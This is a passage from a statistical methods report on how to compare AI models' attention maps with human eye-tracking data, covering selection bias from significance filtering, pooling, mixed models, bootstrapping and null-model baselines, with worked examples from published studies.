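That filter kept about half of the correlations. Li and colleagues' filter kept at most 22% in any comparison between people and models, but it kept both positive and negative ones. These largely cancelled out, so the table doesn't show false agreement.

### The dispute over brain scans

In 2009, brain researchers argued publicly about selected correlations. Studies using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain, had reported correlations above 0.8 between brain activity and personality or emotion. *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (Vul, Harris and colleagues, 2009) argued that these were implausibly high, because noise in both measurements limits how strongly they can correlate. The paper estimated the limit at about 0.74, even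 if the underlying relationship were perfect.

Vul and colleagues asked the researchers behind 55 brain-imaging papers how they had calculated their correlations, and 53 replied. In 28 cases, the researchers had searched the brain for voxels (small cubes of tissue) whose activity correlated with a personality measure, then used the same data to report the correlation in those voxels. Vul and colleagues simulated this procedure on pure noise, with 10 people and 10,000 voxels. With so few people, a voxel needs a correlation above 0.7 to pass the threshold they used, so every correlation found this way is high. They applied the same method to 3,315 stocks over ten trading days and found a set whose prices correlated at −0.87 with the temperature on an Alaskan island.

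One reply, *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009), argued that searching the whole brain is a valid way to find regions with reliable correlations. It accepted that the reported correlations were biased upwards, but put the bias at a modest 0.12. Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies”*, called Vul et al.'s argument overstated and objected to the demand that researchers retract or restate their results. *Discussion of “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies”* (2009) described the problem as a form of selection bias that was neither new nor specific to fMRI.

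These replies are right that a search can correctly detect a correlation and still overstate its size. Similarly, each of Li and colleagues' significance tests on attention maps could be valid, but averaging over only the significant methods would still give a poor estimate of how well a model agrees with programmers.

Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were inflated but blamed small samples and strict thresholds. He imagined a study of 20 people that chooses ten brain regions in advance, so that nobody searches for the best voxels. If the true correlation is 0.4 in every region and the significance threshold is 0.005, only 13% of the tests are significant. The smallest significant correlation is 0.6, and the significant ones average 0.69. Vul and colleagues recommended selecting voxels on one half of the data and measuring the correlation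 on the other, but that wouldn't prevent this inflation if researchers then reported only the significant regions.

Yarkoni's argument also applies to the choice of attention heads. Cross-validation removed the selection bias from Christian and colleagues' scores, but averaging ρ over only the photographs where it was significant would still have inflated the scores.

Stricter significance thresholds make the exaggeration worse. In *Designing Studies and Evaluating Research Results*, Bertoldo, Zandonella Callegher and Altoè (2022) examined a study from the dispute that had found a correlation of 0.88 between distress at social rejection and brain activity in 13 people. They assumed a true correlation of 0.25. At a threshold of 0.05, the smallest significant correlation is 0.55 and the average significant one is 2.6 times too large. At 0.001, these figures rise to 0.80 and 3.3. Correcting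 for multiple tests is therefore useful for deciding which Java methods show agreement, but it increases the exaggeration if only the significant correlations are then averaged.

Later evidence supported the suspicion that the early brain correlations were far too large. *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues, 2022) used three datasets totalling about 50,000 people. In the dataset analysed most closely, the largest replicated correlation between a single brain feature and a behavioural measure was 0.16. Even with samples of 1,000 people, half of the significant correlations were at least twice their true size. Yarkoni has since disowned his own 2005 finding of a correlation of about 0.75 between brain activity and choices. In *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*, he writes that significant effects from low-powered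 studies can't be taken at face value.

### Comparing models on different Java methods

Each mean in Li and colleagues' table is an average over a different set of Java methods. The methods that were significant for GPT-4 may differ from those that were significant for StarCoder, and there may be more or fewer of them. A difference between two means can therefore come from the methods rather than the models.

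The filter can even reverse the order of two models. This invented example has three methods of 50 tokens, with a cut-off of 0.28.

| | Method 1 | Method 2 | Method 3 | Mean of all | Mean of the significant ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Model B | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Model B agrees better with the programmers than model A does on every method, but its mean is lower when only significant correlations are counted. The filter drops model A's weaker correlations but keeps model B's, which are just large enough to be significant and so lower its mean.

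This matters for two of the study's remarks. Li and colleagues write that showing GPT-3.5 two human summaries as examples did not raise its correlations with people. The filtered means, −0.13 against −0.09 for duration and −0.24 against −0.10 for counts, don't establish that, because the two means in each pair may come from different methods. They also observe that NeuralCodeSum, which wrote the worst summaries, seems the most negatively aligned with people, but they add that no significant result supports this, partly because so few methods passed the filter.

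Since the significant correlations all have roughly the same size, the filtered mean mainly depends on how many of them are positive. For NeuralCodeSum and fixation counts, the typical size was about 0.47, so a mean of −0.33 implies that only about one in seven was positive. Even a very weak reversal of the programmers' priorities would be enough to produce such a strongly negative mean. If the true ρ were −0.08 in every method and each method had 30 tokens, the filtered mean would be about −0.33.

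### A second analysis with 48 of 408 pairs

Li and colleagues also asked whether models write better summaries when their attention is closer to the programmers'. An expert rated every summary for accuracy, completeness, conciseness and readability. The researchers then correlated each rating with the ρ between the model's attention and fixation duration, again using only the significant values of ρ.

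The paper doesn't report how many values remained after filtering, but a correlation and its p-value together determine the sample size. For accuracy, the correlation was −0.128 with a p-value of 0.386, which requires a sample of 48. The other three ratings give the same sample size. Six models and 68 methods make 408 pairs, so the filter removed 360 of them, or 88%.

All four correlations were weak, from −0.13 to 0.13, and none was significant. But with 48 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for completeness runs from −0.17 to 0.41 even if the pairs are independent, which they probably aren't, because different models summarised the same methods. The data are therefore consistent with either no relation or a moderate one. Li and colleagues report similar results when analysing each model separately, but that leaves an average of eight pairs per model, and with eight pairs a correlation has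 to reach 0.74 to be significant.

Dropping the middle of a range can make a relation easier to detect because the remaining values are further apart, but here this only partly makes up for the lost data. By a rough calculation, a weak relation between alignment and quality would have to be about 1.5 times as strong to be detected in the 48 pairs as in all 408. The filtered correlation would also overstate the strength of the relation in the full set.

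Filtering the pairs left Li and colleagues with too little data to support their claim that quality and alignment are unrelated, but it did not bias the analysis towards finding a relation where none exists. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes circular analysis as using the same data first to select what to analyse and then to test it. Li and colleagues selected the pairs without using the quality ratings, so their selection could not have favoured a link with quality.

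### What the negative result can rest on

Li and colleagues were open about the filter. They explained it in the methods section, repeated it in the results and the table caption, and reported what share of the methods passed. They also drew a negative conclusion, so they didn't use the filter to make a weak result look impressive. They acknowledged that the mismatch might come from SHAP instead of a real difference between people and models.

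Their conclusion that agreement isn't widespread is still justified, but the evidence for it is the share of methods with significant correlations, not the filtered means. Comparisons between the two human measures and between models show that the methods were long enough for the test to detect strong correlations. If the true ρ between a model and the programmers had been 0.4 in every method, and each method had 30 tokens, about 40 of the 68 correlations would have been significant, or about 25 with a true ρ of 0.3. The highest number observed for any combination was 15.

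But 15 is the highest of twelve results. The 48 significant pairs in the second analysis are a better guide to the typical number, because they cover all six models. They average 8 methods per model, compared with 3.4 expected by chance. This excess could come from autocorrelation of about 0.5 in both maps, with no real relation between them, or from real differences between methods. If each method had 30 tokens and the true correlations varied around zero with a standard deviation of 0.14, about 48 pairs would be significant. Li and colleagues may therefore be right that the relationship varies between methods, but the variation would be much smaller than a split between 0.5 and −0.5 suggests.

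The signs of the 48 significant correlations are more informative than their total number. If the positive and negative correlations were similar in size, the means in the table imply that about 16 were positive and 32 negative, while chance alone would produce about 10 of each. A weak positive relation in all the methods would have produced mostly positive correlations, so the signs are evidence against even weak general agreement.

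They also hint at a slight tendency for the models to rely on tokens that programmers look at less. This difference could be real. In a separate analysis that sorted the tokens of all the methods into 18 categories, without a significance filter, the models relied more than people on comments, return values, literals and assignments, and less on method calls. But the tendency could also come from how the researchers combined scores. A long token, such as a comment, can collect more fixations because it gives programmers more to look at. The model's score doesn't grow with length in the same way, because it is an average over the token's fragments.

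The abstract's claim of "no statistically significant relationship" between the models' focus and the programmers' attention goes further than this evidence. Some methods did have a significant correlation, and the study never tested whether the average correlation over all 68 methods differed from zero.

Reporting every ρ would have made that test possible. If the correlations had a standard deviation of about 0.23, which fits the number of significant pairs in methods of 30 tokens, the average for each model would have a margin of error of about 0.06. The study could then have shown whether average agreement was close to zero or slightly negative, not just that few methods reached significance. A plot of the 68 values would have shown whether they had one peak or two. Yarkoni advised brain researchers to report all correlations with confidence intervals, and studies of attention maps should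 also report the number of tokens in each item.

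## How should results from many items and people be combined?

A study with 200 photographs and 22 viewers can produce 4,400 comparisons between a model's attention and a person's, but readers usually want one number. The researcher can compute ρ for every viewer and photograph and average the results. Another option is pooling, which puts the units of all items into one list and computes a single ρ. The researcher can also average the viewers' maps for each photograph and compare the model only with that average. The three methods can give very different results from the same data.

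### Averaging the correlations

Averaging the per-item correlations keeps each comparison within one item, so it fits the usual claim that a model tends to rank the units of an item as people do. It also gives a simple test of whether the average agreement differs from zero. The researcher computes one ρ for each of k items (averaged over people if there are several), takes the mean and standard deviation s of these values, and divides the mean by its standard error, s/√k.

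If the true ρ were 0.2 in each of 40 sentences of 20 words, only about five correlations would be significant on their own, but the mean of all 40 would be about five standard errors from zero. The test also remains valid when neighbouring words have similar scores. Such autocorrelation makes the correlations between unrelated maps vary more from sentence to sentence, and s measures that variation directly.

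Plain averages of correlations are slightly too low, because the sampling error of a correlation is lopsided when the true value isn't zero. Many researchers therefore average on the Fisher z scale and convert back:

mean ρ = tanh( (1/k) Σ arctanh(ρᵢ) ).

Averaging correlations with the Fisher z transformation slightly overestimates the true value. For Pearson's r, with normally distributed data and 20 units, the average for a true correlation of 0.40 is about 0.41 with the transformation and 0.39 without it.

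The choice between a plain mean and a Fisher mean matters more when agreement varies between items. Two items with correlations of 0.1 and 0.9 have a plain mean of 0.50 and a Fisher mean of 0.66, because the Fisher transformation stretches the scale near 1. Christian and colleagues used Fisher z, but the effect is small with correlations as low as theirs. If a model's correlations had a mean of 0.24 and a standard deviation of 0.25, the Fisher mean would be about 0.26. Short sentences cause a worse problem, because a perfect match has an infinite z and chance produces one in every 120 five-word sentences on average. One such sentence makes the average infinite, and leaving it out biases the average downwards, so a plain average is safer.

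Both averages give a 5-word sentence as much weight as a 50-word one, although the shorter sentence's correlation is much noisier. Weighting each z by n − 3, where n is the number of words, would give the two sentences weights of 2 and 47. This is the most precise method if the true correlation is the same for every sentence, but if it varies, the result mainly describes the long sentences.

### How pooling creates agreement

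Pooling adds differences between items to the comparison, and these may be unrelated to attention. For example, many papers divide each map by its total. This doesn't change ρ within an item, but it gives the average word a score of 0.20 in a 5-word sentence and 0.05 in a 20-word sentence, in both the human and the model maps.

Suppose the two maps are unrelated within each sentence, but in both maps every word of the short sentence scores higher than every word of the long one. The short sentence takes ranks 21 to 25 (mean 23), and the long one takes ranks 1 to 20 (mean 10.5). The overall mean is 13. The order within sentences contributes nothing on average, so the expected numerator of ρ is 5 × 10² + 20 × 2.5² = 625. The denominator is 25 × (25² − 1)/12 = 1,300. The expected pooled ρ is therefore 625/1,300, or 0.48, which is above the critical value of 0.40 for 25 units, even though the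 two maps share only the effect of sentence length.

Overlap between scores in a real corpus weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. Sentence lengths might typically differ from the average by a factor of 1.6, and scores within a sentence by a factor of 2.2. If both are log-normal, unrelated maps would have a pooled ρ of about 0.27.

Pooling can also hide agreement. Suppose only the model's scores sum to 1, while the person's are in milliseconds and cover the same range in both sentences. Even if the two rankings match perfectly within each sentence, the pooled ρ is only about 0.68. Converting each score to a percentile within its own sentence before pooling prevents both problems.

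Brandl and colleagues computed Spearman's ρ both on pooled data and as an average over sentences. On film reviews, attention traced through all the layers of the transformer BERT had a correlation of 0.62 when pooled and 0.63 when averaged. On Wikipedia sentences, the values were 0.56 and 0.61. Pooling therefore didn't inflate BERT's agreement with readers, probably because the human scores were fixation times, which don't automatically shrink as a sentence gets longer.

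Pooling all the words instead of averaging over sentences did change the order of the models. On the Wikipedia sentences, a small self-attention network scored 0.49 with pooling, just below the 0.51 of the E-Z Reader, a psychological model of eye movements. With averaging, the network scored 0.61 and the E-Z Reader 0.56. Pooling also makes significance easy to reach. The roughly 400 sentences in each task contain around 7,000 words, so by the ordinary formula a pooled ρ of 0.03 would be significant at the 0.01 level.

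Position within an item can distort a pooled correlation, just as length can. *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026) studied people and 17 language models completing sequences such as AAABAAA, where the answer is B. The researchers summarised gaze in a grid of eight patterns by seven positions and correlated its 56 cells with a matching grid of attention from "novelty heads", which favour a symbol that appears only once. The average ρ across models was −0.05. It rose to 0.37 after they subtracted each position's average over the eight patterns from both grids.

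Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The heads and the people gave more attention to different positions overall, yet their attention shifted in similar ways when the pattern changed. The adjusted correlation was positive in all 17 models, but this is weaker evidence than it appears. Every model was compared with the same human grid, so a quirk of that grid could have affected all 17 results.

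### Counting one prediction many times

*Predicting Human Visual Attention on Words in Source Code* pools words from many methods. Its human score is the share of viewing time that a programmer spent on each word, which tends to be lower in longer methods. Its model score comes from attention weights, which sum to 1 over the input and so also tend to be lower in longer methods. Pooling can therefore create agreement between the two scores just because the methods differ in length.

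One of the study's tables suggests that the effect was small, at least for the agreement between programmers. It breaks that agreement down by participant for five sets of code, labelled A to E. The 45 correlations range from 0.08 to 0.57 and average 0.37, while the pooled value for the same dataset is 0.38. The check is imperfect because each set may itself combine several of the dataset's 40 methods.

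The study also pairs the model's single prediction for a word with the gaze data from every session in which someone read it. If ten programmers read a method of 100 words, the list has 1,000 pairs but only 100 different predictions. This repetition makes the sample look much larger than it is, though it doesn't create a correlation where there is none.

The formula for dependent units from earlier in this report shows by how much. Suppose that m people read each word and that their scores correlate at c. The copies of the prediction correlate at 1, so the effective sample size is

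N / (1 + (m − 1)c),

where N is the number of pairs. With m = 10 and c = 0.38, the 1,000 pairs are worth about 226 independent ones, before any allowance for similar neighbouring words. An ordinary test with n = 1,000 would find a significant correlation for about 35% of unrelated models. The study's table of correlations has no p-values, so the repetition didn't lead to a false claim of significance there. It did give more weight to words that more people read.

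### Averaging people first

Averaging people's maps removes individual noise and so raises ρ. Classical test theory, the branch of psychology that deals with measurement error, gives the size of the increase. Rescale every person's map to a variance of 1, and let c be the average correlation between two people. The mean of k maps then has a variance of (1 + (k − 1)c)/k, while its covariance with the model's map is the same as for a single person. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviation gives

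ρ(mean map) ≈ ρ(individuals) × √( k / (1 + (k − 1)c) ).

When viewers described the scene, Christian and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.248 between two viewers, and their best model scored 0.222 against individual viewers. The table shows what that model would score against averaged maps.

| Viewers in the average | Expected ρ of the same model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.39 |
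| 22 | 0.42 |
| Unlimited | 0.45 |

These values are approximate, because the theory is for Pearson correlations and averaging heatmaps isn't the same as averaging ranks. Still, a study reporting 0.42 against a mean map may have found no more agreement than one reporting 0.22 against individuals. Readers can compare the two studies only if both report the number of people and the correlation between those people's maps.

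Pinier and colleagues report an exploratory comparison that fits this pattern. The correlation with gaze was 0.55 for the novelty profile and −0.39 for a profile that favours repeated symbols. The "participant means" were 0.41 and −0.28. They don't explain how they computed either pair. If the larger values use the group's gaze map and the smaller ones average over individuals, the ratio of smaller to larger value implies a correlation of about 0.5 between two participants for both profiles. Averaging would then have strengthened both the positive and the negative correlation, as the formula predicts.

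Averaging also affects comparisons that involve only people. To measure how much attention changes between their two tasks, Christian and colleagues correlated the average human maps from the two tasks and got 0.658. Their two LSTM models scored 0.745 and 0.767 on the same measure. They concluded that these models' attention changed less between tasks than people's.

But the human maps contain noise from the limited number of viewers, and the models' maps don't. By the same theory, the human maps would correlate at about 0.74 if each task had unlimited viewers, which is almost as high as the LSTM models' correlation. With only one viewer per task, they would correlate at about 0.19. The gap between people and the LSTM models may therefore be mostly due to noise, but the transformer models' scores are much lower (about 0.35), and that difference is real.

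An average attention map can also fail to match any individual viewer. If half the viewers look only at the face on the left and half only at the face on the right, the average map shows attention on both. A model that divides its attention between the faces would match the average almost perfectly and each viewer much less well. Studies that average people's maps before comparing them with the model's should also report how well the model matches individuals.

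### Items and people are both samples

Researchers usually want to know about photographs and viewers in general, so the photographs and viewers in a study are both samples. The psychologist Herbert Clark made this argument about words in 1973. Language researchers were testing whether their results would hold for other people but not for other words, a mistake he called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy.

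A mixed model separates these sources of variation. For person p and item i, with the correlation on the Fisher z scale,

z(p, i) = μ + a(p) + b(i) + e(p, i).

Here μ is the average agreement, a(p) measures how much more or less the model agrees with person p than with others, b(i) does the same for item i, and e(p, i) is the rest. The model treats a, b and e as random draws with variances σₐ², σ_b² and σₑ². If each of P people sees each of I items, the variance of the overall mean is

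σₐ²/P + σ_b²/I + σₑ²/(PI).

The next table uses an invented example with 22 people and 200 photographs. The standard deviations are 0.03 between people, 0.12 between photographs and 0.20 for the remaining variation.

| What the analysis treats as a random sample | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|
| 4,400 independent correlations | 0.0035 |
| People only | 0.0071 |
| Photographs only | 0.0090 |
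| People and photographs | 0.0110 |

Treating all 4,400 correlations as independent gives a standard error less than a third of the correct one. Adding viewers lowers the standard error, but even with unlimited viewers it would still be 0.0085 because there are only 200 photographs.

Some researchers run one test over items and another over people, and claim a general result if both are significant. This is slightly too lenient, because each test ignores part of the variation. Clark recommended a combined statistic, which for two t values is

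1/t² = 1/t₁² + 1/t₂².

If both separate tests give a t of 2.5, the combined value is 1.8, which is below the usual threshold of about 2.

Comparing two models needs more terms, because one model's advantage may itself vary between people and between items. Let x be +½ for one model and −½ for the other:

z = μ + δx + a(p) + b(i) + c(p)x + d(i)x + g(p, i) + e.

The average difference between the models is δ. The terms c(p) and d(i) allow that difference to vary with the person and the item, and g(p, i) covers anything about one person's map of one item that affects both models equally. If each person sees every item, subtracting one model's score from the other's cancels a, b and g, but not c and d. In simulations published in 2013, Barr, Levy, Scheepers and Tily showed that leaving out terms like c and d when the difference does vary produces too many false positives. They recommended including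 every such term that the design allows, although it is often difficult for software to estimate them all from a small study.

### Two analyses of the same captioning models

Christian and colleagues ran two analyses that treat people and photographs differently. Their main analysis, the sign-flip test, uses one difference between models per photograph, averaged over viewers. It treats the photographs as a sample and the viewers as fixed. The researchers drew the photographs at random from those in a large public collection that showed at least one person. The p-value therefore supports generalizing the result to other photographs of this kind, but not to other viewers.

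Their secondary analysis is a mixed model fitted to 38,956 correlations. It has random effects for each viewer and for each combination of viewer and photograph, but no separate effect for photographs. It also has no terms like c(p) and d(i) above, which let the difference between models vary. The estimated difference between decoders was 107 standard errors from zero, compared with about 17 for the largest effect in the sign-flip tests.

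That 107 is far too high because the mixed model counts each viewer as new evidence, even though a model has the same map of a photograph whoever is looking at it. If the LSTM's map of one photograph happens to be good, it gains an advantage with nearly all the viewers at once. A rough calculation from the published effect sizes puts the standard error over photographs at 0.003 to 0.005, compared with 0.0006 in the mixed model. The difference between decoders would then be about 13 to 27 standard errors from zero. That is still strong evidence of a difference, but one a tenth as large would also have looked conclusive in the mixed model, even though it could have been due to chance.

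Separate evidence supports extending the result to other viewers. When the researchers repeated the comparison with blurred maps, they measured the effects across participants. The smallest effect was 0.81 standard deviations, which is about four standard errors from zero with 22 or 27 participants. All the participants were undergraduates, so the evidence is stronger for other students than for people in general.

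Neither analysis treats the networks as a sample. The study compares one trained network of each type, and training the same design again from a different random start could give different attention maps. Researchers would have to train each design several times to measure that variation.

### Resampling items and people

If the mixed model's assumptions seem doubtful, a bootstrap can replace it. The researcher randomly draws 22 people from the 22 and 200 photographs from the 200, both with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. The researcher then recomputes the average correlation, or the difference between two models, from this sample and repeats the whole process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is an approximate 95% confidence interval.

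Resampling both people and photographs gives a slightly too wide interval, because it counts the leftover variance σₑ²/(PI) about three times. In the invented example, this raises the standard error from 0.0110 to 0.0118, a small increase that is worth accepting to avoid specifying a model. Resampling only the photographs would ignore differences between people, and resampling the 4,400 correlations separately would ignore both kinds of dependence.

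The bootstrap causes a larger error if the researcher averages people's attention maps before computing ρ. A resample of 22 viewers contains many duplicates, so its average map is about as noisy as an average of 11 different people. The model that scores 0.42 against the real average would typically score about 0.40 in the resamples, so the interval would be too low. Computing ρ against each viewer's map and then averaging the results avoids this bias.

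### Comparing two models with the same human map

Sometimes a researcher has only one item, such as a long source file, and wants to know which of two models matches a programmer better. The two correlations aren't independent because they share the human map, and the models' maps usually resemble each other too. A test introduced by Dunn and Clark in 1969 takes this into account:

z = (z₁ − z₂) √(n − 3) / √(2 − 2q),

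where z₁ and z₂ are the Fisher z values of the two correlations and q is the correlation between their sampling errors. A later version by Hittner and colleagues estimates q from r₁₂, the correlation between the two models' maps, and r̄, the average of the two correlations with the human map, computed through Fisher z:

q = ( r₁₂(1 − 2r̄²) − ½r̄²(1 − 2r̄² − r₁₂²) ) / (1 − r̄²)².

For example, suppose two models correlate at 0.50 and 0.35 with a programmer's attention over 100 tokens, and at 0.80 with each other. A test that treats the correlations as independent gives a z of 1.3, which isn't significant. With the formula above, q is 0.76 and z is 2.6, or 2.5 with the adjustment for Spearman's ρ. Accounting for the dependence increases z because most of the noise in the human map affects both models in the same way. As before, n has to be the effective number of units if neighbouring tokens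 have similar scores.

With many items, a paired test on the per-item differences, such as the sign-flip test, is simpler. Subtracting one model's ρ from the other's on each item accounts for the dependence without a formula for q, and the result generalises to other items.

van Dyck, Denzler and Gruber (2022), in *Guiding Visual Attention in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, used the Hittner version in a study of 360 photographs. They trained an image classifier in three ways: on ordinary photographs, on photographs blurred wherever people hadn't looked, and on photographs blurred wherever people had. They trained 23 copies of each version from different random starts and averaged the results, which reduces the influence of any single training run. The median agreement with human gaze, on the Fisher z scale, was 0.24 for ordinary training, 0.23 for the version that kept what people looked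 at, and 0.10 for the version that blurred it. The last version was significantly worse than the other two (z = 4.07 and 3.23). The other two didn't differ (z = −0.10), so training on what people looked at had not made the classifier's attention more human.

van Dyck and colleagues also ran Wilcoxon tests, which compare ranks, but these appear to have been unpaired. The test statistic for ordinary training against the worst version is 77,332, while a paired test on 360 photographs can't exceed 64,980. An unpaired test treats the two sets of scores as if they came from different photographs, so differences between photographs add noise to the comparison. That makes it harder to detect a real difference between models. Here it found the same two differences as the Hittner test, but a paired test would have had a better chance of detecting a small benefit from training on what people looked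 at.

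## What should an observed correlation be compared with?

Christian and colleagues averaged their viewers' gaze over 199 photographs and used the average to predict gaze on the 200th. The average map contains no information about the 200th photograph, yet in the description task its correlation with individual viewers' gaze was 0.233. The best of the four captioning models, which had processed the photograph, had a correlation of 0.222.

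Both scores are far enough above zero to be statistically significant. But zero is the expected correlation between maps that have nothing in common, and most attention maps have something in common. People look near the middle of most photographs and spend longer on long words, and many models' scores follow similar patterns for reasons unrelated to the content. It is more informative to compare the observed correlation with the correlations from a null model that keeps these patterns and from a simple predictor such as the average map, and with the agreement between people.

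### Human maps of other items

One null model changes only the pairing of the maps. The researcher correlates the model's map of each photograph with the human map of a different one, averages the results, and repeats this for several thousand random pairings. As in the permutation tests described earlier, the p-value is based on how many random pairings give an average at least as high as the correct pairing does. Unlike shuffling or shifting scores within an item, this leaves the central peak of both maps in place, so centre bias raises the random averages as much as the correct pairing's average.

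Figures from Christian and colleagues suggest how high the random averages could be. Their best model's maps correlated with the average gaze map at 0.55, and the average gaze map correlated with viewers' maps at 0.233. If maps of different photographs share only the central pattern in the average gaze map, the model's map of one photograph should correlate with a viewer's map of another at about 0.55 × 0.233, or 0.13. That is more than half of the 0.222 the model reached when both maps were of the same photograph.

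The test is harder to run on text because sentences and methods differ in length. Researchers can swap maps between items with the same number of words, or match words by their relative position.

Mismatched maps can also be used to train a control. Knights (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, fine-tuned a vision transformer on human attention maps for 10,000 photographs, recorded with a mouse instead of an eye tracker. He trained a control network in the same way, but paired each photograph with another photograph's map, so the control could learn only where people look in general, not where they look in a particular photograph. On 5,000 other photographs, the tuned network matched people better than both the control and the original network on all five measures, including Pearson's r and NSS.

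The control had still moved towards people on the three biases that Knights examined.

| | Original network | Control | Tuned network | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra attention to people and animals over inanimate objects | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.029 | 0.077 |
| Extra attention to small objects over large ones | −0.007 | 0.000 | 0.009 | 0.030 |
| Entropy of the map, in bits (lower is more focused) | 15.42 | 15.41 | 15.38 | 14.99 |

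The control showed about half of the tuned network's shift towards people and animals, about 40% of its shift towards small objects and just over a quarter of its fall in entropy. Without a control, a researcher would have attributed all of these changes to gaze on the particular photographs.

Knights concludes that correctly matched maps specifically strengthened the preference for people and animals, but his comparison with the control doesn't test this. The comparison uses only attention on people and animals, which was 0.36 in the tuned network and 0.34 in the control. Attention on inanimate objects was also higher in the tuned network, at 0.33 against 0.31, so most of the difference is a shift from the background to objects of any kind. He also compares only one network of each type, so some of the gap could come from chance differences in training.

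### Networks with random weights

Another null model has the same architecture as the network under study but random weights. It has learned nothing, so any agreement it shows with people must come from the architecture, the input or the method of analysis.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations while scanning its brain. A standard analysis found brain activity that appeared to respond to the photographs, because the researchers had not corrected for the number of tests. The 2025 paper repeats the demonstration by replacing all the weights of the transformer BERT with random numbers and running the network on 300 film reviews. For each layer, the analysis reduced the network's average activity to its principal components (the main directions in which it varied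 between reviews) and correlated each component with whether the review was positive or negative. Some of the correlations had p-values below 0.05.

These correlations are between a network's activity and a label, not between attention maps, but the same lesson applies. With 300 reviews, a correlation of only 0.11 is significant, and about one test in twenty would reach it by chance. The paper deliberately omits a correction for multiple comparisons and states that Bonferroni or Benjamini-Hochberg would probably remove these results.

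A correction for multiple tests can't remove a real effect that is unrelated to training. In a second analysis, a simple classifier predicted the sentiment of reviews from the random network's activity better than chance. This effect is real because random layers scramble the words of a review without erasing them, so "excellent" and "awful" still produce different activity that a classifier can learn to distinguish.

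The paper's appendix compares trained networks with 100 random ones, using the same kind of p-value with random networks in place of random pairings.

Every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but no layer was significantly better than the random networks. Only the middle layers were significantly better than the random networks at predicting parts of speech. The third task was to predict the coordinates of places from their names. The word representations that enter the network already explained about 45% of the variation in coordinates. Random layers lowered this to about 38%, and the trained network's last layers were clearly better than the random ones.

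A comparison of attention maps can use the same test, with the average ρ over items as the score. With twenty random networks, the p-value can be as low as 1/21, or 0.048. A random network could score well. In a language model that reads from left to right, random weights usually make each token divide its attention almost evenly among itself and the tokens before it. The second token then gives half its attention to the first, while the fiftieth gives each token only 1/50. If a researcher scores tokens by the average attention they receive from later ones, as Paltenghi and colleagues did, the first token of a 50-token method scores 0.071 and the forty-ninth scores 0.020. The map ranks the tokens from first to last, so it will correlate with the gaze of any programmer who spends longer on the start of a method.

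Some researchers keep the trained weights and disrupt only the attention. In *Attention, not scale, drives human-AI alignment in multimodal language prediction*, Kewenig, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) had people watch six-second film clips and rate how relevant each was for predicting an upcoming word. The confidence of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, rose slightly with these ratings. The relation reversed when the researchers made CLIP's attention uniform or shuffled it between image patches. They concluded that agreement with people depends on what the attention has learned. However, forcing a network to use attention it wasn't trained with damages it, and damage alone should weaken the relation, not reverse it. The two changes also had exactly the same estimated effect, which is odd given how different they are. A network trained from the start with uniform attention would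 be a better comparison.

### A predictor that ignores the photograph

A trained network can beat both null models and still do worse than a simple rule. Christian and colleagues scored several such rules in the same way as their models. The centre prior is the average gaze map from the other photographs. GBVS, spectral residual and Itti-Koch are older formulas that predict gaze from visual contrast or unusual patterns. The maps of people and faces come from human annotations of the photographs. Molmo and Qwen3.5 are large pretrained models. The percentages in the table are relative to the average correlation between two viewers, which the researchers call the human upper bound.

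| Map | ρ, description task | % of upper bound | % after controlling for the centre | % of upper bound, social task | % after controlling for the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional encoder, LSTM decoder | 0.222 | 89 | 54 | 89 | 68 |
| Vision transformer, LSTM decoder | 0.206 | 83 | 63 | 81 | 66 |
| Convolutional encoder, transformer decoder | 0.152 | 61 | 48 | 74 | 54 |
| Vision transformer, transformer decoder | 0.118 | 48 | 36 | 57 | 52 |
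| Molmo | 0.234 | 94 | 89 | 86 | 78 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.163 | 66 | 32 | 76 | 54 |
| Centre prior | 0.233 | 94 | −3 | 74 | −2 |
| GBVS | 0.229 | 92 | 21 | 76 | 20 |
| Spectral residual | 0.191 | 77 | 72 | 68 | 60 |
| Itti-Koch | 0.103 | 42 | 41 | 37 | 35 |
| Edges | 0.198 | 80 | 66 | 67 | 53 |
| Outlines of people | 0.200 | 80 | 72 | 98 | 92 |
| Faces | 0.195 | 79 | 54 | 87 | 67 |

In the description task, the centre prior scored higher than all four trained models. In the social task, where viewers said what a person in the picture was paying attention to, the outlines of people scored higher than all four models.

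The columns headed "after controlling for the centre" use a partial Spearman correlation, which measures the agreement left between two maps after removing what each shares with a third. With h for the human map, m for the model's map and c for the centre prior,

ρ(h, m | c) = (ρ(h, m) − ρ(h, c) ρ(m, c)) / √( (1 − ρ(h, c)²)(1 − ρ(m, c)²) ).

The partial rank correlation is the same as ranking all three maps, predicting the human and model ranks from the centre prior's ranks with a straight line, and correlating the prediction errors. For the convolutional encoder with an LSTM decoder, the three pairwise correlations are 0.222, 0.233 and 0.55. The formula gives 0.12, close to the published average of 0.109.

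The upper bound needs the same adjustment, because centre bias also accounts for part of the agreement between viewers. In the description task, the adjustment lowers the bound from 0.248 to 0.203, so 0.109 is 54% of the adjusted bound.

The control changes some of the study's conclusions. The LSTM decoders still scored higher than the transformer decoders with the same encoder, but with a convolutional encoder in the description task, the difference shrank from 0.070 to 0.011 and was no longer significant (p = 0.055). Before the control, convolutional encoders scored higher than vision transformers in every comparison. After it, the vision transformer scored higher among the LSTM models in the description task (63% against 54%), and the two were nearly equal in the social task. GBVS lost most of its score because its maps are almost identical to the centre prior (correlation of 0.93), while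 Molmo lost very little.

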